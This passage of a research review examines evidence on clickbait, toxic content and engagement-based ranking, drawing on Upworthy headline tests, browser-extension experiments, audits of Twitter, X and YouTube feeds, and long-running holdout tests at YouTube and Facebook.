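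The experiment didn't measure clicking, which is its main weakness as evidence about clickbait. Clicks are private, unlike likes, comments and shares, which other people can usually see.

### What Upworthy's readers clicked on

Upworthy, a website founded in 2012, was an early and very successful publisher of clickbait. Its editors usually had to propose 25 headlines for each story. The site then showed the most promising ones to visitors at random and counted the clicks. According to Upworthy, the public archive of these tests covers 2012 to 2015. Because every headline in a test led to the same story, researchers can separate the effect of the wording from the appeal of the subject.

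*Negativity drives online news consumption* (Robertson, Pröllochs and colleagues, 2023) started with 22,743 tests from the archive and kept 12,448 after applying filters registered in advance. These tests contained 53,699 headlines, which were shown 205 million times and received nearly 2.8 million clicks, with an average click rate of 1.39%. In a headline of average length, about 15 words, each additional negative word (such as "wrong" or "awful") raised the click rate by 2.3%, and each additional positive word (such as "love" or "beautiful") lowered it by 1.0%.

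Those percentages are relative. One more negative word would lift a click rate of 1.39% to about 1.42%, or three extra clicks in 10,000 showings. A single test would need roughly two million showings of each headline to have an 80% chance of detecting such a small difference, but the average headline in the data got about 3,800. Robertson and colleagues could measure the effect only by pooling thousands of tests. A recommender pools data in much the same way, so it could learn to favour negative wording even if no single headline's data showed the pattern.

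Changing the whole headline can affect clicks far more than changing one word. In a test of four headlines for a story about a girl and some cartoons, "I Knew Which One She's Pick, But It Still Crushed Me" had a click rate of 1.10%, while the least successful headline had 0.66%. All four withheld what the girl had said, and the most successful one didn't mention the cartoons.

The archive's main limitation, which that example also shows, is that Upworthy was mostly testing clickbait against other clickbait, so its data can't establish how well a plain headline would have done. A negative word is also not a sign of clickbait. The headline "Mayor John Doe Resigns Amid Scandal" has one, but it tells the reader the whole story. The study is strong evidence that wording alone changes what people click on, but only indirect evidence that withholding information or exaggerating does.

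Rasmussen, Rathje and colleagues (2025), in *Negativity and Identity Language Have Additive Effects on Online News Consumption*, analysed 43,932 headlines and found that the effects of negative language and of language about group identity add up. Banerjee and Urminsky (2024), in *The Language That Drives Engagement*, studied the language in headline experiments more broadly. In their January 2021 draft, they warned that their results came from an exploratory dataset and would probably change with the confirmatory data. When researchers test many features of headlines, some will seem to matter by chance. Robertson and colleagues guarded against this by registering their hypotheses first and testing them on data they received only after a journal had accepted the plan.

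Honest edits can also increase clicks. Harvard Magazine's *Simple Headlines Are Better* (2024) describes research on headlines from Upworthy and the *Washington Post*, in which common words with fewer syllables attracted more readers. Editors therefore can't tell from click rates alone whether a headline did better because it was clearer or because it teased readers more.

### Why ratings and clicks disagree

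Low click rates explain part of the conflict. Upworthy's headlines averaged one click for every 72 showings. A reader who says "I'm unlikely to click on that" is almost always right, and would still be right about a headline with twice the click rate. But a recommender that ranks by clicks would score the second headline twice as high. Readers can therefore rate both headlines "unlikely" even when the difference in click rates determines which one the recommender shows.

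People are also more reflective when they answer surveys than when they scroll. In Kleinberg and colleagues' terms, the reflective self fills in the questionnaire, but the impulsive self may do much of the clicking. In PsyPost's *A particular type of language boosts online news consumption study suggests*, Robertson describes a habit of reading bad news during the Covid pandemic: "I knew it made me feel bad, but I kept going back". A researcher who asked Robertson about that habit would have reached the opposite conclusion about the appeal of bad news from one who counted the visits.

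A ranker learns mainly from behaviour, which includes likes and comments as well as clicks. It does not receive the answers people give to researchers, though a platform can run its own surveys and use the results in ranking. If people do withhold likes and comments from clickbait, as Vijaykumar's participants said they would, a value function that weights those actions heavily should rank clickbait lower than one that relies on clicks. The experiment is therefore more informative about a service like X, whose formula counts likes and replies, than about a site that orders headlines by click rate.

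### Hiding toxic posts for six weeks

A longer field experiment tested whether content that people may dislike can still hold their attention, although it studied toxic posts and comments, not clickbait. Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Jiménez-Durán and colleagues (2025) recruited 742 people, mostly through Twitter advertisements, to install a browser extension. Their paper, *Toxic Content and User Engagement on Social Media*, is forthcoming in the *American Economic Review*.

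For two weeks the extension only recorded what people did. Over the next six weeks it hid toxic text on Facebook, Twitter and YouTube from 391 randomly chosen participants, without telling them. It scored each post or comment with software that predicts what share of human raters would call it toxic, and hid anything that scored above 0.3. It left no gap where the text had been, so most users would not have noticed. Hiding the text reduced the average toxicity of what participants saw by 73%.

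| Outcome | Facebook | Twitter | YouTube |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of content hidden | 4.9% | 7.2% | 6.3% |
| Active time per day | Down 1.3 minutes (9.2%) | No significant change | Down 0.6 minutes (6.8%) |
| Clicks to open comments | Down 24% | Down 13% | Not reported |
| Likes, posts and other visible reactions | Down 10%, weak evidence | No significant change | Slightly up, weak evidence |

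The last two rows support the distinction between private and public engagement. Hiding toxic content clearly reduced clicks that nobody else could see, but had little or no effect on visible reactions. Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues suggest that people may read toxic content without wanting to be seen endorsing it. The same could easily be true of clickbait.

Participants also spent 1.8 more minutes a day on other social networking sites, mainly ones such as Reddit, so competitors gained much of the lost time. Advertising impressions fell by 27% on Facebook and 6% on Twitter. A platform that hid toxic posts when its rivals did not would therefore risk losing revenue to them.

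### The survey experiment on curiosity

To find out why toxicity increases engagement, Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues recruited 4,120 American adults for what looked like a transcription job. Each person copied out two practice posts, the second in either a toxic or a milder version. In one pair, for example, the toxic version expressed hatred of Black people and the milder one hatred of Mondays. Another pair had an obscene insult and a polite equivalent. Below the post was a link to three comments, and participants knew that opening it would not affect their pay.

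About a third of participants opened the comments. Toxic versions raised that share by 6.1 percentage points overall, and the hateful post raised it by 9.4 points. But participants whose practice posts included the hateful version found them less entertaining, rating them 24 out of 100 on average, compared with 35 in the group that read about Mondays. The obscene insult made the posts slightly more entertaining, but its effect on clicks was smaller and not statistically significant.

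The researchers also asked participants how much they would want to transcribe 100 more posts. Those who had seen the hateful version asked for $0.62 more than those who had seen its counterpart, on an average of about $13.60. This suggests the hateful post was unpleasant to read, but the difference was no longer significant when the researchers left out participants from a pilot study.

Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues attribute the extra clicks to curiosity. This is plausible, since the link hid what others had said, but they did not measure curiosity. Each condition used only one post, so the results may depend on the particular sentences. The experiment still shows that people can be more likely to open the comments under a post they find less entertaining.

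### Doubts about the size of the effect

Cunningham criticised a 2023 version of the study, which found that filtering out about 7% of content cut people's consumption on Facebook by about 20%. That effect seemed far too large to him, while the effects over time looked very weak. He also found it hard to follow the argument that the results did not come from different kinds of people dropping out of the two groups.

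The January 2025 draft gives fairly convincing evidence that dropouts did not skew the results. At least 91% of the treatment group and 87.5% of the control group stayed to the end, and the difference was not significant. People who had seen more toxic content or spent more time online beforehand were no more likely to leave. The draft also reports that the fall in engagement was stable from week to week, but this finding uses a broad index that the researchers added to their original plan. That index fell by 0.054 standard deviations, compared with 0.032 for the index they had registered in advance.

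The size of the effect on Facebook is still hard to explain. The extension hid 4.9% of content there, but the number of posts and comments that Facebook loaded for each user fell by 23%, even counting the hidden ones. On Twitter it hid a larger share, and the number loaded didn't fall. The statistical evidence also weakened when the researchers accounted for the tendency of one person's days to be similar. The effect across all three platforms was then significant only at the 10% level, although the effect on Facebook was still significant at 5%.

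Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues still report in their abstract, revised in May 2026, that hiding toxic content reduced time spent, content consumed and advertising impressions. The abstract does not address Cunningham's objections, so the answers to them come from the 2025 draft. It also leaves out that draft's statement that engagement and welfare are not necessarily aligned. Hiding toxic content probably reduced engagement on Facebook, but the exact size of the reduction should not be relied on.

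### What carries over to clickbait

The finding about toxicity and time spent may not apply to clickbait. Cunningham says that demoting clickbait tends to help retention, while demoting abuse does not. Hiding clickbait for six weeks might therefore increase the time people spend on a platform, even if it reduced their clicks at first.

People are not always better off without the content they engage with reluctantly. *Social Media Toxicity and Mental Health* (Beknazar-Yuzbashev, Capozza and colleagues, 2026) reports a similar six-week experiment with 664 users of Facebook, X and Reddit. Hiding toxic posts worsened symptoms of anxiety and depression by 0.15 standard deviations, while hiding an equal share of harmless posts at random had no such effect. Users who had toxic posts hidden from them also felt lonelier, perhaps because many of those posts came from people they knew or from their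 own political side. Clickbait from an unfamiliar website seems much less likely to make people feel connected to others.

The evidence on clicks is more relevant to clickbait, because opening hidden comments is similar to opening an article whose title leaves something out. In both cases, people click before they know whether the content is worth it. The toxicity experiments therefore make it more plausible that people with a low opinion of clickbait still click on it, but they don't measure how often that happens.

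### From single items to a ranking system

Each Upworthy test compared different headlines for the same story, whereas a recommender chooses between different stories, so even a perfect experiment of this kind wouldn't show what a recommender does with clickbait headlines. Click rates in the archive ranged from zero to almost 15%, so an advantage of 2.3% would often not change the order in which a recommender ranks stories. It would matter most between stories with nearly equal scores.

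A test that counts one click at a time also can't show whether readers will tire of a style. Upworthy's click rates were lower for stories it published later, which Robertson and colleagues take as a sign that its style of headline worked best while it was new. If so, the problem of clickbait may partly correct itself as readers get used to it. But the site's audience may also have changed as it grew, which could explain the lower rates. And even if readers do tire of one style of teasing headline, publishers can switch to another.

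The toxicity experiment shows a little about how rankers respond to a change in users' behaviour. The extension hid toxic posts after the platform had sent them, without the platform's knowledge. Treated users could no longer react to those posts in that browser, so a ranker that learned quickly from each person's behaviour might have started sending them fewer. But the platforms kept sending both groups content of almost identical toxicity, with average scores of 0.064 for treated users and 0.063 for the others. This is weak evidence against a fast feedback loop, because participants did around 40% of their Facebook and Twitter browsing on other devices, where they could still react to toxic posts. Six weeks may also be too short for a ranker to adjust, and rankers draw on the behaviour of millions of other people.

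Researchers can learn more about ranking by changing the ranker. Northwestern University (2026) describes a two-month experiment, covering about 20 million posts, that compared an engagement-based feed, a chronological feed and a third feed. The third demoted toxic posts and very frequent posters, and promoted constructive dialogue. It reduced exposure to toxic content without making the platform less enjoyable. Researchers could run the same comparison for clickbait if they also rated the posts the ranker had to choose from.

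## Outside audits of YouTube, Twitter and X

Researchers outside a company can rarely change its ranker, but they can record what it recommends and compare that with a baseline, which is what the same person would have seen under a simpler rule. On Twitter (renamed X in July 2023), the usual baseline is the chronological feed, which shows the newest posts from accounts the user follows. If posts in the ranked feed are angrier than those in the chronological feed, the user's taste in accounts can't fully explain the difference, because the chronological feed reflects that taste too.

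YouTube's recommendations have no such obvious baseline, so auditors often study them with test accounts. The Star's *YouTube’s recommendations send violent and graphic gun videos to 9-year-olds, study finds* (2023) describes a nonprofit's test with two accounts that imitated nine-year-old boys who liked video games. The nonprofit clicked on recommended videos with one account and ignored them with the other. The accounts were otherwise identical, so the clicks should explain any systematic difference in what YouTube recommended next.

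Test accounts are easy to control, but they have no preferences of their own. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025), a study of which accounts Twitter's ranker made more visible, describes the common objection that rankers learn from what people do, so a test without real users can't separate what the ranker amplifies from what people seek out. Two of the most informative audits of Twitter and X therefore collected the feeds of real users.

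### The Twitter audit of 2023

Milli and colleagues audited Twitter over two weeks in February 2023, and X has since changed the ranker they studied. They recruited 806 American users through a crowd-working site. A Chrome extension copied the first ten tweets in each person's ranked feed while hiding them from view. At the same time, the researchers collected the ten newest tweets from accounts the person followed. Participants then rated both sets of tweets, mixed together in random order.

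| Difference between the ranked and chronological feeds, in standard deviations | All tweets | Political tweets |
|---|---|---|
| Anger the author expressed | +0.47 | +0.75 |
| Anger the reader felt | +0.27 | +0.37 |
| Reader's wish to see tweets like it | +0.06 | −0.18 |

A standard deviation measures how widely ratings vary, here within the chronological feed. If the ratings followed a bell curve, a difference of 0.47 would mean the average ranked tweet was angrier than about 68% of chronological tweets. A difference of 0.06 is barely noticeable, since the average ranked tweet would be rated higher than only 52%.

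The ranked feed was also more partisan and more hostile to the reader's political opponents, by 0.24 standard deviations in each case. Readers felt worse about the other side after reading it and slightly better about their own. They also reported more anger, sadness, anxiety and happiness, the four emotions the survey covered. Milli and colleagues had expected the ranked feed to make people happier and less angry, because platforms choose rankers that bring users back.

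Readers may misjudge an author's mood, especially when they disagree with the author, so Milli and colleagues also had GPT-4, a language model, answer the questions about the tweets themselves. Its answers led to broadly the same conclusions, although it could read only the text, not the images or linked pages.

Users liked the ranked tweets very slightly more, so these results don't show that ranking made Twitter worse for them overall. In Twitter's internal tests, the ranked feed had made people spend more time on the platform, but the extra time came with almost no gain in how much people wanted to see the tweets. For political tweets, the ranker did worse than showing the newest ones.

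The audit is only indirect evidence about clickbait. Participants judged whether tweets were angry, partisan or hostile, not whether they withheld or exaggerated anything.

### Ranking the same tweets by what people wanted

Milli and colleagues used the survey answers to build a third feed from the same tweets. Each tweet scored 1 if the participant wanted to see more like it, 0 if they were indifferent, and −1 if they did not want more. The new feed contained the ten highest-scoring tweets, with ties broken at random. Its tweets were happier and less angry, sad, anxious and partisan than those in Twitter's ranked feed.

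The feed also had the unwelcome side effect of showing readers fewer tweets from their political opponents, which accounted for almost all of its drop in partisanship. Readers' choices reduced hostility toward their own side but left hostility toward the other side about the same. How readers felt about either side afterwards did not differ significantly between this feed and Twitter's.

An earlier Facebook study found the opposite for groups defined by race or religion. Engagement ranking increased people's exposure to their own group, and ranking by stated preference reduced it. Milli and colleagues suggest that people may favour their own political side partly by deliberate choice, and not just from impulsive bias that a survey would filter out.

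Milli and colleagues tried breaking ties between tweets by putting those without hostility first. This greatly reduced hostile content without showing readers more from their own side. The tie-breaking rule had a lot of influence because ties must have been common, with only three possible scores for about twenty tweets. Readers might accept civil posts from the other side, but the pool may have contained very few, since it held only about twenty tweets and the engagement ranker chose half of them. A platform could choose from thousands of posts.

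### X's feed and its users' values

In *Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm is a reflection of value tensions*, Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues (2026) examined whether X favours posts that express its users' values. In September and October 2024 they recruited 715 American users, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each person completed a questionnaire about 19 basic values, such as caring, tradition and personal freedom. A browser extension collected posts from the ranked "For You" feed and the "Following" feed, and a language model trained on human judgements labelled the values in each post.

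The researchers then estimated how each value affected the chance that a post from a followed account would appear in the ranked feed. X tended to promote posts that expressed conformity to rules, security and tradition, and to demote posts that expressed caring or concern for nature. Posts from accounts the user doesn't follow can't explain this result, because the comparison excluded them.

Finally, they correlated each person's ranking of the values with several other rankings. A correlation of 1 means two rankings are in the same order, −1 means they are in opposite orders, and 0 means they are unrelated.

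| A person's own values compared with the values in | Democrats | Republicans |
|---|---|---|
| Posts the ranker favoured | −0.23 | −0.04 |
| Posts they liked | 0.25 | 0.22 |
| Posts they reposted | 0.41 | 0.28 |
| Posts they replied to | −0.07 | 0.06 |

People chose to follow accounts that broadly matched their values, with an average correlation of 0.30 and no difference between the parties. For the posts the ranker favoured, the average correlation was −0.15. In a second, preregistered study, the correlation was again negative for Democrats (−0.20) but slightly positive for Republicans (0.04). The gap between the parties therefore looks more reliable than the claim that the feed conflicts with everybody's values.

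The negative average shows that X tended to promote values its users rank low. It does not establish that X worked out what each person disliked and recommended more of it because, as the paper describes the calculation, the researchers averaged their estimates of what X favours across participants and compared each person's values with those averages.

Stanford University's *How ‘For You’ feeds amplify outrage* (2026) says that X's feed drifts further from what users care about as the algorithm gets better at reading their behaviour. That would be drift in the strict sense, but the study didn't test it. To do so, Epstein and colleagues would have needed to follow the same users while X's predictions improved.

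### Replies as a possible cause

Epstein and colleagues suspect that replies are responsible. People mostly like and repost things that fit their values, but they also reply to argue. Replies made up only 6.8% of the engagement in the study, but in code Twitter released in 2023, a predicted reply counted up to 27 times as much as a predicted like. A Democrat who argues with a post could therefore see more posts like it, argue with those too, and see still more.

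This is plausible, but the evidence is limited. The engagement data cover 961 likes, reposts and replies by 149 people. If 6.8% of those were replies, the finding about replies is based on about 65 of them, split between two parties. The researchers call for a larger study that tests the cause directly. An experimenter could, for example, reduce the weight on replies for a random group of users and check whether their feeds then matched their values more closely.

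X may have made a similar change. In 404 Media's *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* (2026), Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, accepts that the ranker once favoured replies but says this "is no longer true". He says the model that predicts replies was the largest cause of rage bait in people's feeds. In July 2026, X multiplied that model's weight by 15 for posts by friends, which Bier says cut rage bait by an order of magnitude.

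Bier had access to the ranker, and his account supports the researchers' suspicion. It also means the 2024 data no longer describe X's feed. But Bier gave no figures that outsiders could check, and did not explain how X measures rage bait. The reported change helps friends' posts overtake strangers' posts, but it may not reduce the reward for angry replies to strangers. In the weights reported from X's code in August 2026, a predicted reply still counted ten times as much as a predicted like.

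Some of the same researchers have built a browser extension that reorders the feed by values the user chooses. *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms* (2025) reports that the extension can give people a noticeably different experience from X's own ranking. Epstein told 404 Media that such feeds could also become echo chambers. Milli and colleagues found much the same danger when they ranked tweets by stated preference.

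### Whether YouTube's recommendations get worse along a chain

Unlike the audits of Twitter and X, which only compared feeds, *Algorithmic Content Recommendations on a Video-Sharing Platform Used by Children* followed a chain from one YouTube recommendation to the next. Radesky, Bridgewater and colleagues (2024) expected the recommendations to get worse along the chain.

In January 2022 a researcher searched YouTube for 12 terms popular with school-aged children, such as "Minecraft" and "MrBeast", on a new laptop without logging in. The researcher played the first video in the results, saved the grid of 12 recommendations that appeared at the end, and picked the next video from it at random. Repeating this until each search had produced 20 grids gave 2,880 thumbnails. Coders then scored each thumbnail for six features, without knowing how far into the sequence it had appeared.

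| Feature of the thumbnail | Share of thumbnails | Trend over 20 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Drama and intrigue | 91.5% | None detected |
| Visual loudness (e.g. garish colours, huge text) | 79.1% | Slight rise |
| Lavish excess and wish fulfilment | 44.7% | None detected |
| Creepy or bizarre images | 44.6% | None detected |
| Violence, peril and pranks | 40.6% | None detected |
| Gender stereotypes | 18.2% | Slight fall |

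The feature closest to clickbait is "drama and intrigue", which includes images made deliberately vague or strange to arouse curiosity. It appeared almost everywhere, but it became no more common along the chain of recommendations. The two trends that were statistically significant were tiny, with correlations of 0.09 and −0.08. On this test, YouTube's recommendations were full of attention-seeking thumbnails but mostly did not drift.

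Radesky and colleagues suggest that these features may have been too common at the start to increase much. That could be true of mild drama and intrigue, but only 35.8% of thumbnails showed drama and intrigue clearly, and 40.6% showed violence, peril or pranks, so both could have become much more common.

Random clicking seems a better explanation. Children don't choose videos at random, and a child who always picked the most frightening thumbnail might have seen more and more of them. Radesky and colleagues considered always clicking on the most eye-catching thumbnail, but there were so many that they couldn't write a reliable rule for choosing one. An earlier study covered in *Systematic review* (Yesilada and Lewandowsky, 2022) found that YouTube's recommendations rarely led from safe to unsafe children's videos but often led from one unsafe video to another. A random clicker would soon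 leave a cluster of unsafe videos, while a child who liked them might stay.

The test also began with a grid that the recommender had already chosen, so it would have missed a sudden drop in quality between the search results and that grid. Because the researchers didn't rate a sample of all the videos YouTube could have recommended, they couldn't tell whether the recommender favoured dramatic thumbnails or whether nearly every video on these subjects had one. Twenty videos is closer to one long sitting than to months of use, and a logged-out browser has no viewing history from earlier visits.

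### Videos that claim to teach

Children's educational videos with eye-catching thumbnails also tend to get more views. Choi, Go and Park (2025), in *Capturing Children's Attention*, analysed 38,598 videos from top-ranked children's channels on YouTube. Videos had more views when their thumbnails were bright and saturated, included text, or showed objects instead of people.

However, the thumbnails added little to the researchers' ability to predict views. Their model explained 90.7% of the variation in views without information about thumbnails and 92.5% with it, so thumbnails accounted for about a fifth of the remaining variation. Even that may overstate their effect, since channels that can afford good design may attract more views for other reasons. A bright thumbnail also isn't necessarily misleading, and view counts don't measure whether viewers learned anything.

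*YouTube Viewing and Content Quality in Toddlers* (Woods, McClure and colleagues, 2026) came closer to measuring educational quality. The researchers coded 1,032 videos from the viewing histories of two-year-olds, mostly collected between 2022 and 2024. A video earned the top score only if it had a clear learning goal and taught in a way that suits toddlers, for instance by repeating an idea in different settings or pausing for the child to answer. A video that only recited colours or numbers got the middle score.

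Of the videos that the coders could judge for educational content, 16.7% got the top score, 33.0% got the middle one, and about half had no educational content. Distracting effects, such as needless animations and sounds, appeared in 39.1% of all the videos. These figures describe what toddlers watched, not what YouTube recommended, because viewing histories don't record who chose a video, and a parent may have searched for it.

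AI-generated videos have since added to the problem. *How generated AI videos are distorting your child’s YouTube feed*, a 2026 New York Times investigation by Lajka, describes a review of more than 1,000 videos that YouTube recommended to young children. Many of the AI-generated videos came from channels that claimed to teach toddlers and preschoolers about letters or animals. In one version of "Old MacDonald Had a Farm", a horse with two arms and four legs hatches from an egg. The clips lasted about 30 seconds at most, which left little time for the repetition that helps small children learn.

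The reporters watched popular children's channels in a private browser and then scrolled through the short videos that YouTube recommended, 15 minutes at a time. In one session, after a CoComelon video of "Wheels on the Bus", more than 40% of the videos appeared to contain AI-generated images. The investigation doesn't report an average across sessions, but a campaigner in the Brookings Institution's panel discussion *Behind the Screen* (2026) cited 40% as though it applied to recommendations after popular preschool shows in general.

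A high share of AI-generated videos among recommendations also doesn't prove that the ranker amplifies them. The same campaigner, Rachel Franz of the group Fairplay, pointed out that some AI channels publish thousands of videos a month, while a traditional animation studio may publish a few. If 40% of the videos available to recommend were AI-generated, a recommender that picked at random would show them 40% of the time. To find out whether YouTube amplifies them, auditors would need to know what share of the children's videos it could have recommended were AI-generated.

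If children see the poor videos because the ranker places them above others, YouTube could change its ranking formula. If they see them because so many are uploaded, YouTube may need to limit what enters the pool. After the Times sent YouTube five channels as examples, YouTube stopped them from earning advertising revenue and blocked them from YouTube Kids, its app for children. YouTube does not require creators to label animated AI videos for children.

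The label "educational" is a poor guide to a video's quality. Jenny Radesky, who worked on both the thumbnail and toddler studies, told the Brookings panel that creators add the alphabet and some colours to a video and call it educational in the title. David Lowenstein, a former PBS Kids executive on the same panel, argued that the use of AI matters less than whether the makers designed the video around how children develop. One creator interviewed by the Times, who had taught at a Montessori school, defended her AI videos by saying that established children's channels also rely heavily on visual effects.

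### Snapshots, volunteers and a baseline that ranking has shaped

Most of these audits compare feeds at one point in time, so they can show a gap in quality but not whether it is growing. The two audits of Twitter and X were about a year and a half apart, but they can't show a trend either, because the first measured emotions and hostility and the second measured values. To detect drift, researchers would have to repeat the same measurements on the same kinds of users for several years.

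The people in such audits are also unusual, because they must agree to let researchers record their feeds and must have a desktop browser that can run the extension. In the Twitter audit, 53% of participants were under 35, compared with 33% of Twitter users in a 2020 national survey, and 56% were Democrats, compared with 43%. Epstein and colleagues found a much larger mismatch for Democrats, so a sample with too many of them would overstate the average mismatch. The researchers used quotas to guard against this, but these don't correct for differences between people who will install such an extension and people who won't.

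An even harder problem is that past ranking has shaped the baseline. In *The political effects of X's feed algorithm*, Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues (2026) randomly assigned active American users of X to a ranked or chronological feed for seven weeks in 2023. Nature Asia reports that people with the ranked feed became more likely to follow conservative activists. Switching from the ranked feed to the chronological one had little effect on whom people followed.

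Turning the ranker off may not undo its effects, according to Digital Content Next, a trade body for online publishers. People keep following the accounts the ranker led them to, and posts from those accounts then fill the chronological feed as well. If the ranker led someone to follow ten angry accounts last year, posts from those accounts now make the chronological feed angrier too. An auditor who compares the two feeds would therefore underestimate the ranker's full effect.

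### Changes in what people post

Ranking can also change what people post. In *Feed algorithms shape the misinformation supply, not only what users believe*, a commentary in the Harvard Kennedy School Misinformation Review, Clementson (2026) argues that research on viewers overlooks this. Experiments on Facebook and Instagram during the 2020 US election changed what people saw without measurably changing several of their political attitudes. In Clementson's view, such findings don't settle whether ranking does harm, because ranking also rewards some messages, shows people what spreads, and gradually changes what is available to everyone.

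The argument is about misinformation, but it also applies to audits of clickbait. If average clickbait ratings rose from 3 to 5 out of 10 in the chronological feed and from 5 to 7 in the ranked one, an auditor who measured only the difference between the feeds would get 2 both times and miss the rise. Auditors should therefore publish each feed's ratings as well as the difference.

Real-world evidence on the supply of content is mixed. When Beknazar-Yuzbashev and colleagues hid toxic posts from people for six weeks, those people's own posts became less toxic. A ranker that shows users more toxic posts may therefore lead them to write more. But they may simply be copying the tone around them, rather than acting strategically as in the creator game.

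In *Does User Engagement Shape Congressional Candidates' Issue Agendas on Twitter?*, Ramaswamy and Bailey (2026) analysed more than 3.4 million tweets by candidates for the US Congress in the 2020 and 2022 elections to test whether the reward of engagement changes what people post about. Tweets about divisive subjects such as guns and abortion got far more engagement than tweets about the economy or health care. Candidates still posted mainly about the issues that voters cared about most, and even those who gained the most engagement from divisive subjects were no more likely to raise them.

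Ramaswamy and Bailey found that the extra engagement shrank as candidates posted more about divisive subjects, and they suggest that candidates also feel accountable to voters. Diminishing returns and accountability could restrain other creators too, but accountability seems much weaker for an anonymous channel that earns money from views. The owner of a channel that teaches the alphabet badly, for example, faces no election and may never hear from a dissatisfied viewer. The study covers the subjects candidates chose, not their tone or wording, so more sensational tweets about health care would not have affected the result.

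## Platforms' own long-running tests

Unlike outside auditors, companies can withhold a ranking change from randomly chosen users for months or years and compare how often they and other users come back. Few of the results have become public, and many of those come from leaked documents or employees' recollections. Most of the public results concern YouTube in the early and mid-2010s and Facebook between 2018 and 2020, so they don't describe today's feeds.

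### YouTube's move from clicks to watch time

Cristos Goodrow, an engineering director at YouTube, took charge of search and recommendations in early 2011, when the team's main goal was more views. In Business Insider's *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, Goodrow recalls that the team used machine learning to maximise clicks, and views surged. But people often went from video to video without finding what they wanted. Someone looking for footage of a fight might click on a picture of a punch and get a man in his living room talking about the fight, and the system counted each such click as a success.

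On 15 March 2012, YouTube made watch time the deciding factor in what it suggested, and views fell by about 20% in a day. According to Goodrow, as many people visited the site as before, and watch time rose significantly. YouTube (2012) explained the change to creators in a post on 6 September, reporting that watch time had risen immediately and had kept rising as engineers made further adjustments. The company later extended the change to search and summed up its experiments there as "less clicking, more watching".

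Goodrow's account is some of the best inside evidence of drift, because the team noticed the mismatched videos after training the recommender to maximise clicks. Creators seem to have responded too. One who had quit a job to make what Goodrow calls misleading videos phoned YouTube to complain about lost income. But that is a single anecdote, and Goodrow gives no figure for how common such videos were before or after the change.

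The evidence on retention is weaker than later summaries suggest. Cunningham and colleagues write that the switch increased retention in the long run, citing Goodrow's 2021 description of the recommender, in which YouTube reports the 20% fall in views but gives no retention figure. The public accounts support the more modest claim that visitor numbers held steady while people watched for longer.

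Longer viewing doesn't prove that people were happier with what they watched. In an interview with WNYC Studios, Goodrow compared ranking by clicks to a camera shop that recommends its bestseller, and ranking by time watched to asking customers how much they liked the camera afterwards. The comparison overstates how well watch time measures satisfaction, because nobody asked viewers what they thought. In Kleinberg and colleagues' model, sessions also get longer when content is padded or hard to stop watching.

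Creators soon tried to exploit the new measure. By September 2012 some were shortening their videos and others were lengthening them, and YouTube told them that neither would necessarily help. Fortune (2019) reported complaints from inside and outside the company that watch time had rewarded outlandish and offensive videos. By then YouTube was working on a measure of "quality watch time" but had not decided how it would work.

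### Demoting "trashy" videos

In 2015, YouTube noticed sensational, tabloid-style videos on people's home pages and began to demote them. Cunningham and colleagues cite Goodrow's account of a test of this change, which appears in a book by the investor John Doerr. Three weeks after the ranker started demoting videos classified as "trashy", watch time was down by 0.5%. After three months, it had recovered and risen above that of a holdout group.

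Goodrow's 2021 post also gives a figure of 0.5%, but as a rise in watch time over two and a half months, compared with placing no limits on such videos. The two accounts probably describe the same test. They are consistent if watch time went from 0.5% below the holdout to 0.5% above it, though someone may also have remembered one figure and used it for both the fall and the rise. Neither account gives the size of the groups or a margin of error. Goodrow also argues in the post that "responsibility is good for business", so YouTube had a reason to pick a test in which limiting these videos increased watch time.

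Trashy videos aren't always clickbait, either. A video of a celebrity's public meltdown may deliver exactly what its title promises.

### Facebook's holdout without quality terms

Facebook ran a similar experiment in the opposite direction, ranking the feeds of a random group of users with fewer quality terms. These are the parts of the value function that lower a post's score for faults such as spam or a misleading title. Employees called this group the "minimal integrity holdout". The biggest impact came from switching off the terms for clickbait and for ad farms (websites that exist mainly to show advertisements).

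After one month, these users were more active by most measures and saw around 0.4% more posts. After two years, they were less active than users whose feeds had all the quality terms.

Cunningham and colleagues took the one-month result from a 2019 internal document in FBarchive. According to New America's *Meta's Missteps*, Harvard's Public Interest Tech Lab uses FBarchive to give access to the documents that Frances Haugen leaked from Facebook. The two-year result comes from a 2023 book by the journalist Jeff Horwitz, who told Tech Policy Press that he had more than 20,000 pages of unredacted documents. The evidence is therefore second-hand but probably well founded. Its main gap is that Cunningham and colleagues give no figure for the two-year decline, which could be large or barely measurable.

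The group also lost several quality terms at once, so clickbait may not account for the whole decline. But the test probably understates what would happen if Facebook dropped its clickbait penalty for everyone, because publishers had little reason to produce more clickbait for one small group while the penalty still applied to the rest of their audience.

The reversal could have happened without drift. These users' feeds may have been worse by the same amount for the whole two years, while the users gradually lost the habit of opening the app.

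Activity is also only a proxy for whether people were better off, which has been hard to measure directly in long tests. In 2018 Facebook changed its ranking to favour what it called meaningful social interactions, and for six months it kept a holdout group without the change for comparison. A survey of 100,000 people found no difference in general well-being between the two groups.

### Why a two-week test would have chosen wrongly

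The early results show roughly what each team would have seen if it had decided after an ordinary launch test.

| Change | Early result | Later result | Decision on the early result |
|---|---|---|---|
| YouTube ranks by watch time, not clicks | Views down 20%, watch time up | Watch time still rising months later | Reject if judged by clicks, launch if judged by watch time |
| YouTube demotes "trashy" videos | Watch time down 0.5% after three weeks | Watch time above the holdout after three months | Reject |
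| Facebook removes quality terms | Impressions up about 0.4% after a month | Activity lower after two years | Launch |

In the last two rows, the lower-quality feed does better in the short test but not in the longer one. The 2012 change differs because watch time rose at once, so a short test would have given the right answer as long as the team ignored the fall in clicks.

Short tests can mislead because clickbait attracts clicks immediately, while disappointed users may cut back their visits only gradually. Suppose that removing a clickbait penalty makes each visit 0.5% more active, but people visit 0.1% less often with every month. These invented figures reproduce Facebook's one-month result.

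| Time since the change | Activity per visit | Number of visits | Total activity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two weeks | +0.5% | −0.05% | +0.45% |
| One month | +0.5% | −0.1% | +0.4% |
| Five months | +0.5% | −0.5% | 0 |
| Two years | +0.5% | −2.4% | −1.9% |

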